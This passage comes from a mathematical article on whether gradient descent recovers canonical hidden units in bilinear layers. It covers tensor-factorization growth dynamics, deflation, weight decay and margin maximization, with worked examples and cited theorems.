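The weights of a bilinear layer affect its output only through $T$, and the output is linear in $T$, so the usual training losses qualify. With squared error (and a factor of one half), $G_{kij}$ is the average of $e_kx_ix_j$ over the training data, where $e$ is the target minus the layer's output. Then

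$$\gamma=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p\cdot e)(\hat w\cdot x)(\hat v\cdot x)\big]$$

So $\gamma$ measures how closely the unit's activation tracks the remaining error in the direction the unit writes to. A unit grows if it would help correct that error.

The same equations hold for a bilinear layer inside a larger network whose other layers are also training. Changes in those layers alter $G$ over time, but at each moment the bilinear layer's weights still follow the gradient. Weight decay would add terms to the equations, and finite training steps conserve the differences only approximately. Proofs for finite steps are rarer. *Implicit Regularization for Tubal Tensor Factorizations via Gradient Descent* (2024) gives one for small random initialization, but for a different tensor product with its own notion of rank.

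### Two components with different growth rates

Suppose that $\gamma$ stays constant and that all three vectors of a component start with length $a$. Their common length $\ell$ obeys $d\ell/dt=\gamma\ell^2$. This means that $1/\ell$ falls at the constant rate $\gamma$, so

$$s(t)=\Big(\frac1a-\gamma t\Big)^{-3}$$

If one component has $\gamma=1$, another has $\gamma=0.8$, and both start from $a=0.01$, the first reaches size 1 at $t=99$, when the second has size $20.8^{-3}$, or about 0.0001. If both start from $a=0.1$, the first reaches size 1 at $t=9$, when the second has size 0.046. Making the initial vectors ten times shorter therefore makes the second component about 400 times smaller at the time the first reaches size 1.

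For a matrix factorization with the same values of $\gamma$, the size is $a^2e^{2\gamma t}$ and the gap is much narrower:

| Starting length $a$ | Second component when the first reaches size 1, $N=3$ | The same for $N=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.06 |

The wider gap comes with a longer wait at the beginning. The time until the first component reaches size 1 grows like $1/a$ for $N=3$ but only like $\log(1/a)$ for $N=2$. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves the same two scalings for deep networks with smooth activations and one output. The time these networks take to leave the region around zero grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when two layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, and like $1/\varepsilon$ when three do.

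With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.8, the second component would reach size 1 at about $t=124$, only 25 units of time after the first. The growth law delays weaker components, but they stay small only if $\gamma$ falls before they have had time to grow.

### Why spare components stop growing

$\gamma$ falls because the first component removes the error that was making the others grow. Suppose the target is a single component of size 1, and two components of the factorization already point exactly along it. With squared error, both have

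$$\gamma=1-s_1-s_2$$

which is the part of the target still missing. Although $\gamma$ now changes over time, it is the same for both, so $1/\ell_1$ and $1/\ell_2$ fall at the same rate and the difference between them stays constant.

If two components start with lengths 0.01 and 0.008, the reciprocals of their lengths are 100 and 125, and these stay 25 apart during training. When the target is fully learned, the larger component has length almost exactly 1. The smaller one then has length about $1/26$ and size about 0.00006, so the larger component makes up almost all of the learned tensor.

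In a matrix factorization, both lengths would grow by the same percentage, so the second would stay 80% as long as the first, and the two units would end with sizes 0.61 and 0.39. They would permanently share one part of the target, however small the initialization. In a three-way factorization, a small initialization can leave a spare unit close to zero even if that unit could have fit the same part of the target.

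Near-ties are an exception. If the starting lengths are 0.01 and 0.0099, the smaller component still ends up with about 12% of the target. Reducing both lengths tenfold while keeping the 1% difference lowers that share to about 0.07%. Exactly tied components stay tied at any starting scale and end as equal copies. Exact ties have probability zero with a random start, but a layer with thousands of units may well have near-ties.

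### A head start can decide the winner

The component with the largest $\gamma$ need not reach size 1 first. Suppose one component has $\gamma=1$ and starts from $a=0.01$, while another has $\gamma=0.9$ but starts from $a=0.0125$. The second reaches size 1 at $t\approx88$, when the first has size 0.0005. The first, growing alone, would reach size 1 at $t=99$. If both components could fit the same part of the target, the second would fit it while the first was still small.

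This advantage remains when the components start smaller. With constant $\gamma$, a component's size would become infinite at time $1/(\gamma a)$, and from a small start it reaches size 1 shortly before that. The component with the largest $\gamma a$ therefore reaches size 1 first. Dividing both starting lengths by 1,000 leaves their ratio unchanged, so the same component still reaches size 1 first.

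For a matrix factorization, the time to reach size 1 is $\log(1/a)/\gamma$. With the numbers above, this is 4.6 for the component with $\gamma=1$ and 4.9 for the one that starts 25% longer, so the component with the larger $\gamma$ gets there first. The gap between the two times grows as the starting lengths shrink, because the 25% difference only changes $\log(1/a)$ by a constant. Small starts therefore remove the influence of initial lengths for matrices but not for three-way tensors.

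Initial directions also matter, because $\gamma$ is not really constant. While all the components are small, $G$ hardly changes, and gradient flow turns each component's vectors so that its $\gamma$ increases. If $G$ is a matrix with one largest singular value, a component turns towards the corresponding pair of singular vectors from almost every starting point. If $G$ is a three-way tensor, $\gamma$ can have local maxima in several directions, and a component may approach any of them, depending on where it starts.

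Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) prove in *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* that the random start still matters as the starting scale goes to zero. When the target's components are mutually orthogonal, different random starts lead gradient flow to learn them in different orders, even if the components are all the same size.

### The rank-one theorem

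The growth law suggests that a factorization starting near zero should first behave as if it had only one component. Razin and colleagues prove this for tensor completion under three assumptions:

- The loss is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. It must switch to linear at an error smaller than the absolute value of every observed entry.
- The start is balanced, so all the vectors within a component have equal length.
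- One component leads at the start. Its $\gamma$ is positive, and for $N=3$ its vectors are longer than those of every other component by a factor of more than $\|\nabla L(0)\|/\gamma$, where $\|\nabla L(0)\|$ is the length of the gradient at $T=0$.

The Huber loss keeps $G$ constant near zero. While the factorization's output is small, the error at every observed entry stays in the loss's linear range and contributes a gradient of the same fixed size, so the components don't affect each other. The third assumption then guarantees that the leader outgrows the other components. No component can have a $\gamma$ above $\|\nabla L(0)\|$, so the leader's product $\gamma a$ is larger than that of any other component, even one that points exactly along $G$.

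The theorem applies when all the initial weights are multiplied by a small number $\alpha$. According to the theorem, for any time $\tau$, distance $D$ and error tolerance, if $\alpha$ is small enough, the factorization leaves the neighborhood of zero and then stays within the tolerance of a path that a one-component factorization could follow. It stays that close at least until time $\tau$ has passed or the tensor has moved a distance $D$ from zero. At the beginning of this path, the leader's size doesn't depend on $\alpha$, while all other components have sizes of order $\alpha^N$. If all such one-component paths converge uniformly to the same tensor, the full factorization gets arbitrarily close to that tensor too.

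The initialization determines which component leads, since the third assumption concerns only the initial lengths and directions. If another random seed only changes which unit leads, the two runs differ only in how the units are numbered. But the one-component path also depends on the leading component's direction. When different paths end at different rank-one tensors, the theorem gives no reason to expect two seeds to lead to the same one.

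Ordinary random starts almost never satisfy the third assumption. If $p$, $w$ and $v$ point in random directions in $d$ dimensions, $\gamma$ is typically about $\|\nabla L(0)\|/d^{3/2}$. A leading component with a typical $\gamma$ would need vectors about 32 times longer than those of the other components in ten dimensions, and about 11,600 times longer in 512 dimensions. Some components have a $\gamma$ several times the typical value, but that isn't enough to satisfy the assumption when all the initial vectors have similar lengths.

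The theorem also covers only the first component. It doesn't show that a second and third follow, or that training stops at the smallest number of components that fits. The starting scale that the proof guarantees is sufficient shrinks exponentially with $\tau$, and the proof doesn't establish whether realistic starting scales are small enough. Razin's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, restates the theorem, still for the Huber loss.

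### Completion experiments

Experiments suggest that the bias occurs under much broader conditions than the theorem covers. Razin and colleagues built a $10\times10\times10\times10$ tensor of rank five from random vectors and observed 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. They fitted those entries by gradient descent on the squared error, using a factorization with 1,000 components. This factorization has 40,000 weights and can express any tensor of this shape, so the observed entries alone leave a very wide range of solutions.

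The initial weights had standard deviations of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. With smaller initial weights, the components grew more clearly one after another, and the result matched the whole tensor more accurately, including the entries not used in training. When the initial weights were small enough, only five of the 1,000 components moved substantially away from zero. Reducing the standard deviation below 0.005 made no noticeable difference.

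A second experiment used tensors with three indices, like those of a bilinear layer. The target was a $10\times10\times10$ tensor of rank three, with 300 of its 1,000 entries observed, and the factorization had 100 components. Again the components grew one after another, and training reached a low-rank solution. The four-index results also held with the Huber loss, and with 2,000 random linear measurements in place of individual entries. Razin and Cohen had reported the first evidence of this kind a year earlier, also without any penalty on the weights or limit on the rank.

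Training left five components and brought the other 995 close to zero. We can infer more about the units from this than from low rank alone, because a rank-five tensor could be spread across all 1,000 components. The tensor's decomposition into five components is also unique, because random vectors like these satisfy the four-index version of Kruskal's condition. Any five components that reproduce the tensor exactly must therefore be the five used to build it, up to reordering and rescaling.

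The match should be close but not perfect, because the reconstruction in the experiment had a small error and the other components were small but nonzero. Every such successful run should end with nearly the same five components, although they may occupy different positions among the 1,000. This is an inference from uniqueness, since the plots show only the sizes of the components and the reconstruction error, not the directions of the vectors.

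For a bilinear layer, the inference needs the stricter conditions under which the units are unique, because the layer's function determines only the symmetrized tensor, whereas the completion experiments reveal individual entries of the tensor.

Recovering the target's components also requires enough observed entries. When Razin and colleagues used fewer, gradient descent found tensors of lower rank than the target. The bias towards few components then hindered recovery, since a tensor of rank five cannot be the sum of fewer than five components.

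## Does gradient descent recover the target's own components?

If the target's components are mutually orthogonal, gradient descent from a small random start can recover them one by one, as has been proved for two kinds of factorization. If the components overlap, the main guarantee is only that a modified gradient descent fits the tensor as a whole. That is much weaker for studying hidden units, because two runs can fit the same tensor exactly with entirely different components.

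### Fitting a tensor without its components

A symmetric component $u\otimes u\otimes u$ corresponds to the polynomial $(u\cdot x)^3$, and adding components corresponds to adding polynomials. In this notation,

$$x_1^3=\tfrac23\big[(x_1+x_2)^3+(x_1-x_2)^3\big]-\tfrac16\big[(x_1+2x_2)^3+(x_1-2x_2)^3\big]$$

The left side is a target with one component. The right side fits it exactly with four components, none of which points along it.

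An extreme case is lazy training, in which the components start large and barely move from their random starting values, so two seeds would fit the target with different components. *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that lazy training needs on the order of $d^2$ components to fit a random three-way target in $d$ dimensions, even if that target has only one component.

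Wang and colleagues then show that a modified gradient descent, started from small values, needs far fewer model components. For a three-way target with $r$ components and a fixed accuracy, the number needed grows as $r^{7.5}$ and only logarithmically with $d$. The target's components don't have to be orthogonal or even linearly independent. The method penalizes large components, rescales the factorization so that small components grow faster, and regularly replaces the smallest component with a new random one. Replacement helps because three-way problems have bad local minima, unlike the corresponding matrix problems. In their example of such a minimum, all the model's components are copies of one direction, and tilting any of them towards a missing direction raises the loss.

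The proof shows that the learned components stay almost entirely within the subspace spanned by the target's components, but they may point in any direction within it. In *Understanding Deflation Process in Over-parametrized Tensor Decomposition*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2021) note that this result doesn't guarantee alignment with the target's components, and prove alignment for orthogonal targets.

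### How a small component picks a direction

Ge and colleagues study symmetric tensors with four indices, although they expect the results to extend to any number of indices from three upwards. The target is

$$T^*=\sum_i a_i\,u_i\otimes u_i\otimes u_i\otimes u_i$$

where the $u_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors and the $a_i$ are the sizes of the components. The model is a sum of terms $w\otimes w\otimes w\otimes w/\|w\|^2$, with more terms than the target has.

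While all the model's components are small, the error is almost equal to the target, so each component moves as if the others weren't there. Its direction then changes much as in the tensor power method, a standard algorithm for decomposing tensors. The power method takes a vector $w$, multiplies it into all but one of the target's indices, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. If we choose coordinates in which $u_i$ is the $i$th axis, one step replaces $w_i$ with $a_iw_i^3$, apart from the rescaling. Let $q_i=a_iw_i^2$. After one step it becomes

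$$a_i\,(a_iw_i^3)^2=q_i^3$$

so every step cubes the ratio between any two of the $q_i$, and the direction with the largest $q_i$ at the start wins. Suppose the target has two components of sizes 1 and 0.8, and $w$ starts with squared overlaps of 0.4 and 0.6. The values of $q$ are 0.4 and 0.48, so the smaller target component is ahead by a factor of 1.2. After three steps it is ahead by a factor of about 137.

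For a matrix, one step only multiplies $w_i$ by $a_i$, so the advantage of the largest $a_i$ compounds and the starting overlap hardly matters.

Gradient flow picks the same winner. Write $\hat w$ for $w$ scaled to length 1. Near the start, Ge and colleagues find

$$\frac{1}{w_i^2}\frac{d(w_i^2)}{dt}\approx 8a_i\hat w_i^2-4\sum_j a_j\hat w_j^4$$

The sum is the same for every $i$, so the coordinate with the largest $a_i\hat w_i^2$ has the highest percentage growth rate.

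A single component may therefore settle on a small target component. But when the model has many components, each target direction has some that start with an unusually large overlap with it. The best starting overlaps are similar for all directions, so the sizes $a_i$ mostly determine which direction the model learns first. The time to learn a direction is roughly proportional to $1/a_i$, so the model fits the target's components from largest to smallest. This is very similar to deflation, which finds the best single component, subtracts it and repeats on the remainder, but gradient flow does it without explicit subtraction.

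### The theorem for orthogonal targets

Ge and colleagues prove that a modified gradient flow fits any orthogonal target of this form to high accuracy, with probability approaching 1 as the dimension $d$ grows. The number of model components has to grow polynomially with $d$. They also prove that every model component that ends up longer than a small threshold points almost exactly along one target component.

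Their proof needs two changes to gradient flow. Training runs in epochs of increasing length, and in the middle of each epoch the algorithm randomly reinitializes every component below the threshold. This lets them analyze each epoch almost independently of the ones before it.

They also add a small penalty on the squared weights, which stops fitted components from drifting away. Drift can happen when two model components nearly match the same target component but tilt in opposite directions, and one is much smaller than the other. Tilting the small one further can cancel some of the error caused by the large one's tilt, and Ge and colleagues show that gradient flow does tilt it further. The penalty keeps the combined size of the two slightly below $a_i$, so a little of the target component always remains to be fitted, and this remainder pulls both back toward the target's direction.

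Plain gradient descent, without the penalty or the new random starts, behaved the same way in their experiment. It found the target's components one at a time, from largest to smallest. The target had five orthogonal components in ten dimensions, each 1.2 times as large as the next, and the model had 50 components with starting lengths of $10^{-15}$. They trained the model from five random starts.

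### How many units learn each component

Several model components can end up along the same target direction. In this model, a component's percentage growth rate depends on its direction but not on its size. Two components with the same direction therefore keep a fixed size ratio and share the target component, as in a matrix factorization. So the directions are canonical in this model, but the number of units that share each direction is not.

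The division by $\|w\|^2$ is partly responsible, and a bilinear layer has no such division. In a bilinear layer, the larger of two duplicates grows faster, and if both start small enough, the other stays near zero. Yarotsky and colleagues prove a complete version of this for ordinary gradient flow on CP factorizations with at least three vectors per component. They assume an orthogonal target, meaning that its output columns are mutually orthogonal, as are its value rows and its gate rows. As the starting scale shrinks to zero, exactly one model component learns each target component, provided that the model has enough components.

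The random start determines which one learns which. For every pair of a unit and a target component, Yarotsky and colleagues define a clock, which is the time at which the unit would grow to full size along that target component if nothing else interfered. The clock runs faster for larger target components and for better starting overlaps. Training works through the clocks in order and skips any pair whose unit or target component is already taken. For example, suppose two units and two target components have these clocks:

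| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unit 2 | 5 | 9 |

Unit 1 learns A at time 3, so it can't learn B at time 4. Unit 2 can't learn A at time 5 because A is already fitted, so it learns B at time 9.

With another seed, the units would grow at different times, and unit 1 might learn B instead. Both runs would still learn the same set of components, with the three vectors in each component nearly equal in length, so their active units would match up to reordering and sign flips. These units are canonical in the full sense, but only for orthogonal targets and as the initialization shrinks to zero. If the model has fewer units than the target has components, the seed also affects which components it learns, and they aren't always the largest.

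Their theorem covers a loss that compares whole tensors. It applies directly to a layer whose value rows and gate rows read different inputs, if both inputs are one-hot (all zeros except a single 1) and training uses every pair of inputs. It doesn't directly cover a bilinear layer with one shared input, because that layer's function depends only on the symmetrized tensor.

Small starts may still steer training towards one pair of units when many pairs can express the target. For example, infinitely many pairs can express the layer that computes $y_1=x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $y_2=x_1^2-x_2^2$. Suppose that the loss is the squared distance between symmetrized tensors. The theorem doesn't cover this loss, but the units follow the same equations as in the theorem while they are small, and the target is orthogonal when written with the squares $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. A unit that computes one of the squares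 can reach $\gamma=\sqrt2$, whereas one that computes $(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ can reach only 1. A unit with a random start should therefore grow towards one of the squares.

Orthogonality is a strong assumption for a real layer. With 512 inputs, at most 512 value rows can be mutually orthogonal, so a layer with 2,048 active units can't satisfy it. Other recent theory makes similar assumptions. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) mostly studies the identity tensor, which is orthogonal, and finds that the loss curve depends on the number of indices, symmetry, and how the width, dimension and starting scale grow together. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) relaxes the assumption of a small starting scale but still assumes orthogonality.

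### Why overlapping components mislead deflation

For a matrix, subtracting the best rank-one approximation always lowers the rank by one. Three-way tensors are different. Stegeman and Comon (2009), in *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*, give an example that we can write as

$$\Big(x_2+\tfrac{x_1}{\sqrt2}\Big)^3+\Big(x_2-\tfrac{x_1}{\sqrt2}\Big)^3=2x_2^3+3x_1^2x_2$$

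The left side shows that this tensor has two components, about 70.5 degrees apart. Its best rank-one approximation is $2x_2^3$, which points midway between them. Subtracting it leaves $3x_1^2x_2$, which has rank three, so deflation would need four components in total rather than two.

The example is typical. Stegeman and Comon prove that for almost every $2\times2\times2$ tensor of rank two, subtracting the best rank-one approximation raises the rank to three. Deflation does work for orthogonal tensors. In the $2\times2\times2$ case, it works whenever the value rows are orthogonal to each other and the gate rows are orthogonal to each other, whatever the output columns are.

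A slight overlap does little harm. For a sum of two equally large cubes like the ones above, we can calculate how far the best rank-one approximation is from the nearer component:

| Angle between the components | Distance of the best approximation from the nearer one |
|---|---|
| 90° | 0° |
| 85° | 0.5° |
| 80° | 2.7° |
| 75° | 8.7° |
| 70.5° or less | half the angle between them |

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so having a few randomly oriented components should interfere little with recovery. Related features in a trained network could overlap much more.

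### Components that split

Unlike deflation, gradient descent can correct an early mistake, because the components it has already learned keep moving. Suppose that two model components of size 1 both point along $x_2$ and together fit the $2x_2^3$ in the example. If they tilt in opposite directions by the same amount $\beta$, their sum is

$$(x_2+\beta x_1)^3+(x_2-\beta x_1)^3=2x_2^3+6\beta^2x_1^2x_2$$

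Half the squared distance to the target is then $\tfrac32(1-2\beta^2)^2$. It falls as $\beta$ rises from 0 to $1/\sqrt2$, where the two components match the target's exactly. The slope is zero at $\beta=0$, so training may stay near this point for a while before the components separate.

Ge and colleagues saw similar splitting in an experiment with a non-orthogonal target. The target was a $10 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10$ tensor of rank five, and the model had 50 components with starting lengths of $10^{-60}$. Ge and colleagues compared gradient descent with a tensor version of greedy low-rank learning, which adds one component at a time. If gradient descent followed this procedure, it should have passed close to the same intermediate tensors.

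Gradient descent and the greedy procedure agreed only while they fitted the first direction. At around step 450, the loss of gradient descent fell again and some components that were already large grew further. The cosine of the angle between two of these components fell from 1 at step 400 to 0.48 at step 550, so they no longer pointed the same way. By step 800, the model was close to the target tensor. Gradient descent departed from the greedy procedure in the same way in a model with more components (1,000) and smaller starting lengths ($10^{-100}$).

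These runs did fit the target. But uniqueness would guarantee that they found its five components only if exactly five of the model's components had stayed active, and the reported measurements don't show whether this happened.

Because components can split during training, measuring them partway through can also be misleading. In the cube example, two seeds could both give exactly the direction $x_2$ early on, although neither target component points that way. Similarly, two components that look like duplicates early in training may later separate and fit different parts of the target.

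### Targets with no best approximation

If a layer has too few units to fit its target exactly, there may be no best set of units for training to find. The tensor $3x_1^2x_2$ has rank three, but two components can come as close to it as we like:

$$\frac{(x_1+\varepsilon x_2)^3-x_1^3}{\varepsilon}=3x_1^2x_2+3\varepsilon x_1x_2^2+\varepsilon^2x_2^3$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two components have sizes of about 100 and nearly cancel, leaving an error of about 1%. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a better fit but larger components, and no pair of finite components fits exactly. Driving a two-unit model's error toward zero would therefore require its weights to grow without limit.

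*Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* proves that, among tensors with three or more indices, the set of targets without a best approximation of some lower rank has positive volume. A randomly chosen target therefore has a nonzero probability of failing in this way. A best approximation always exists if the target is a matrix or the approximation has rank one.

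### Targets with many shortest factorizations

Addition modulo $p$, a common test task for small networks, shows another way recovery can fail. Yarotsky and colleagues study a network with multiplicative hidden units that receives two integers from $0$ to $p-1$ and must output their sum modulo $p$. With complex weights, the target tensor is a sum of orthogonal components, one for each Fourier frequency, and their theorem applies. With real weights, each pair of opposite frequencies forms a block that needs three components.

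The best single component removes a quarter of the block's squared length. Two components can bring the remaining error as close as we like to a quarter of the squared length, but only if they grow without limit and nearly cancel each other. Three components fit the block exactly. In a run with $p=5$ and seven units, the loss fell in steps of about these sizes. Units already active in a block kept moving as others joined it, and the stages of different blocks were interleaved. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that gradient flow generally behaves this way on the real-valued task.

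The exact three-unit solutions for a block form a continuous family, so even a perfect fit would not give canonical units. We can rotate all the block's output columns by one angle, all its value rows by another and all its gate rows by a third. If the three angles add up to zero (with a suitable choice of sign for each), the components change but the block's tensor stays the same.

As in matrix factorization, gradient flow from a Gaussian initialization is not biased toward any of these rotations. Two runs with different seeds that both fit the target will therefore almost surely end with different units, however small the initial weights are.

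## Do weight decay and long training select particular units?

Weight decay can select particular units because it depends on the lengths of the weight vectors, which can differ between two layers that compute the same function. Long training of a classifier has a similar effect without weight decay, though with weaker guarantees. Neither fully determines the units. In modular addition, where we know what the units look like, different runs learn the same kind of units, but the random initialization determines which ones.

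### The penalty on component size

Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant, to the loss. One hidden unit of a bilinear layer contributes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|p\|^2+\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2\big)$$

Rescaling the three vectors against each other changes this sum but not the component size $s=\|p\|\|w\|\|v\|$. The average of three positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so

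$$\|p\|^2+\|w\|^2+\|v\|^2\ \ge\ 3s^{2/3}$$

with equality when all three lengths are $s^{1/3}$. The smallest penalty for a whole layer is therefore $\tfrac{3\lambda}{2}\sum_h s_h^{2/3}$. Bazerque, Mateos and Giannakis (2013) proved this equivalence for tensor completion in *Rank regularization and Bayesian inference for tensor completion and extrapolation*. *Euclidean-Norm-Induced Schatten-p Quasi-Norm Regularization for Low-Rank Tensor Completion* (2020) gives a more general family of such formulas.

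Because of the exponent $2/3$, the penalty is lower for a few large components than for many small ones. If we split a component into two copies of half the size, the function stays the same but the penalty rises by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or 26%. In a matrix factorization, the smallest value of $\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2$ is $2s$, so the total penalty is proportional to the sum of the sizes, and splitting a component doesn't change it.

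This bias is explicit because it comes from a penalty added to the loss. It isn't evidence that gradient descent would select the same units without the penalty.

### Which units are cheapest

The penalty can separate sets of units that compute the same function:

| Function | Units | $\sum s^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1=x_1^2+x_2^2,\ y_2=x_1^2-x_2^2$ | $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ | 2.52 |
| | $(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ and $(x_1-2x_2)(x_1+2x_2)$ | 4.70 |
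| $4x_1^2+x_2^2$ | $4x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ | 3.52 |
| | $\tfrac12(2x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(2x_1-x_2)^2$ | 3.68 |
| $x_1^2-x_2^2$ | $x_1^2$ and $-x_2^2$ | 2.00 |
| | $(x_1-x_2)(x_1+x_2)$ | 1.59 |
| $x_1^2+x_2^2$ | $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ | 2.00 |
| | $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$ | 2.00 |

The first function is the one with infinitely many two-unit solutions. In the squares solution, each unit has an output column of length $\sqrt2$ and rows of length 1, so the sum is $2\cdot(\sqrt2)^{2/3}\approx2.52$. The products have sizes of about 3.89 and 3.33, so the sum is $3.89^{2/3}+3.33^{2/3}\approx4.70$.

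In fact, the squares are cheaper than any other set of units for this function, however many units the layer has. To see why, replace the outputs with $z_1=(y_1+y_2)/\sqrt2=\sqrt2\,x_1^2$ and $z_2=(y_1-y_2)/\sqrt2=\sqrt2\,x_2^2$. This is a rotation (with a reflection), so it doesn't change the length of any output column. A unit now adds $p_1w_1v_1$ to the coefficient of $x_1^2$ in $z_1$, and $p_2w_2v_2$ to the coefficient of $x_2^2$ in $z_2$. By Hölder's inequality,

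$$|p_1w_1v_1|^{2/3}+|p_2w_2v_2|^{2/3}\ \le\ s^{2/3}$$

Summed over all units, each of the two kinds of contribution must equal $\sqrt2$. Because the exponent is below 1, $\sum s^{2/3}$ is smallest for a given total when a single unit supplies all of it. So $\sum s^{2/3}$ is at least $2\cdot(\sqrt2)^{2/3}$, and only the squares reach this bound. The same argument works for any number of squared units with orthogonal rows and orthogonal output columns.

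Training with a small penalty can also move a layer to the two squares from another two-unit solution. The general solution uses $x_1^2-a^2x_2^2$ and $x_1^2-b^2x_2^2$ with $a<b$. As $a$ shrinks towards 0 and $b$ grows, the units approach the two squares and the smallest penalty for each pair falls steadily. No other pair is a stationary point, so a layer that already fits the function exactly can lower its penalty by moving gradually to the squares while barely changing its output.

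In layers with one output, weight decay selects particular units for some functions but not others. For $4x_1^2+x_2^2$, the penalty is lower for the squares along the two axes than for the rotated pair. This difference depends on weight decay acting on the output weights too. If they are fixed at 1, both pairs have the same sum of squared weights, 5, and the units can be rotated freely, as in matrix factorization. For $x_1^2+x_2^2$, every rotation has the same penalty even with trainable output weights, so weight decay doesn't select any of them. For $x_1^2-x_2^2$, the penalty is lower for the single product than for the two squares, even though the squares use the eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues would read off.

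### How weight decay changes training

With weight decay, a unit whose vectors all have length $\ell$ obeys

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\gamma\ell^2-\lambda\ell$$

where $\gamma$ measures, as before, how much the unit's direction would help to reduce the loss. The unit grows only if $\ell>\lambda/\gamma$. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\gamma=1$, for example, a unit that starts shorter than 0.01 shrinks to zero. Very small initial weights and weight decay therefore work against each other, because too much decay can remove a useful unit before it has started to grow.

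Weight decay also removes duplicates. Suppose two units point the same way, so they have the same $\gamma$, but one is slightly longer. When the longer one settles at $\gamma\ell=\lambda$, the shorter one has $\gamma\ell<\lambda$ and keeps shrinking. Without weight decay, two such units share a target component permanently. In a matrix factorization, they share it even with weight decay, because both grow or shrink by the same percentage.

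With weight decay, differences between the squared lengths of $p$, $w$ and $v$ shrink in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$ instead of staying constant, so a unit becomes balanced even if it started large and unbalanced.

None of this guarantees a global minimum. The penalized problem is nonconvex, and Bazerque and colleagues guarantee only that their algorithm reaches a stationary point, where no small change in the weights improves the objective to first order. Setting every unit's weights to zero gives such a point, whatever the data.

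### Margin maximization without a penalty

A related preference can appear in classification without weight decay. A classifier's margin on an example is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. If every margin is positive, multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification. The weights can therefore keep growing after the classifier gets every training example right.

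Multiplying all the weights of a bilinear layer by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^3$. Networks with this property, for some power $L$ in place of 3, are called homogeneous. For these networks it makes sense to divide the smallest margin by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\|\theta\|$ is the length of the vector of all weights. Maximizing this normalized margin is equivalent to

$$\text{minimizing }\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{with a margin of at least 1 on every example}$$

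For a bilinear layer, the smallest $\|\theta\|^2$ for given component sizes is $3\sum s^{2/3}$, so the problem favors the same units as weight decay.

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) connected this problem to training. They assume that the training loss eventually falls low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and every limit point of the direction $\theta/\|\theta\|$ is the direction of a stationary point of the minimum-norm problem. Their theorem covers gradient flow, and also gradient descent with small enough steps if the network is smooth, as bilinear layers are.

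This preference is implicit, but it acts slowly. The length of the weight vector grows only like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, so with $L=3$ and a constant learning rate, doubling the length eventually requires raising the training time to the eighth power. In Lyu and Li's experiments with image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate. It reached about 0.0012 when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which drove the loss below $10^{-800}$.

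The assumption that the network eventually classifies every example correctly is also restrictive. A language model can't predict every next word of its training text, so the theorem doesn't describe its training. It also doesn't cover regression with squared error, where larger outputs no longer reduce the loss once the fit is exact.

### Why stationary does not mean optimal

A stationary point of the minimum-norm problem can have a norm well above the minimum. For example, replacing every unit in an optimal bilinear layer with two equal copies, each producing half the original output, leaves the margins unchanged but makes the squared norm 26% larger. The new layer is still stationary because the copies keep the original units' directions and all the lengths shrink by the same factor.

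Units with all their weights at zero cause a more serious problem. The gradient for each of a unit's three vectors contains the other two as factors, so these units receive no gradient. The best solution for a narrow layer therefore remains a stationary point in a wider layer whose extra units are all zero, even if using one of them could reduce the norm.

With weight decay, a stronger result holds for the best solution, but it doesn't establish whether training finds that solution. For homogeneous networks, Wei and colleagues (2019) proved that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimum approaches the largest possible value. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) use this theorem in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* to predict hidden units. They also note that gradient descent need not reach the global maximum margin, even in deep linear networks.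 The convergence proof they cite for infinitely wide networks requires $L=2$, which excludes bilinear layers.

### Units for modular addition

In modular addition, the network must output $a+b$ modulo $p$ for two integers $a$ and $b$, which are usually one-hot. (Here $p$ is the modulus, not an output column.) Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied a layer of squared units, each of which adds

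$$\big(f(a)+g(b)\big)^2h(c)$$

to the score of answer $c$. This is a bilinear unit with equal value and gate rows. Gromov found a solution in which every unit has a single frequency $k$:

$$f(a)=\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}a+\varphi_1\Big),\quad g(b)=\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}b+\varphi_2\Big),\quad h(c)=\cos\Big(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}c+\varphi_3\Big)$$

with phases that satisfy $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$. Expanding the square gives one useful term, proportional to $\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p\big)$, which is largest at the right answer. The other terms depend on the phases, so they can cancel between units that share a frequency but have different phases.

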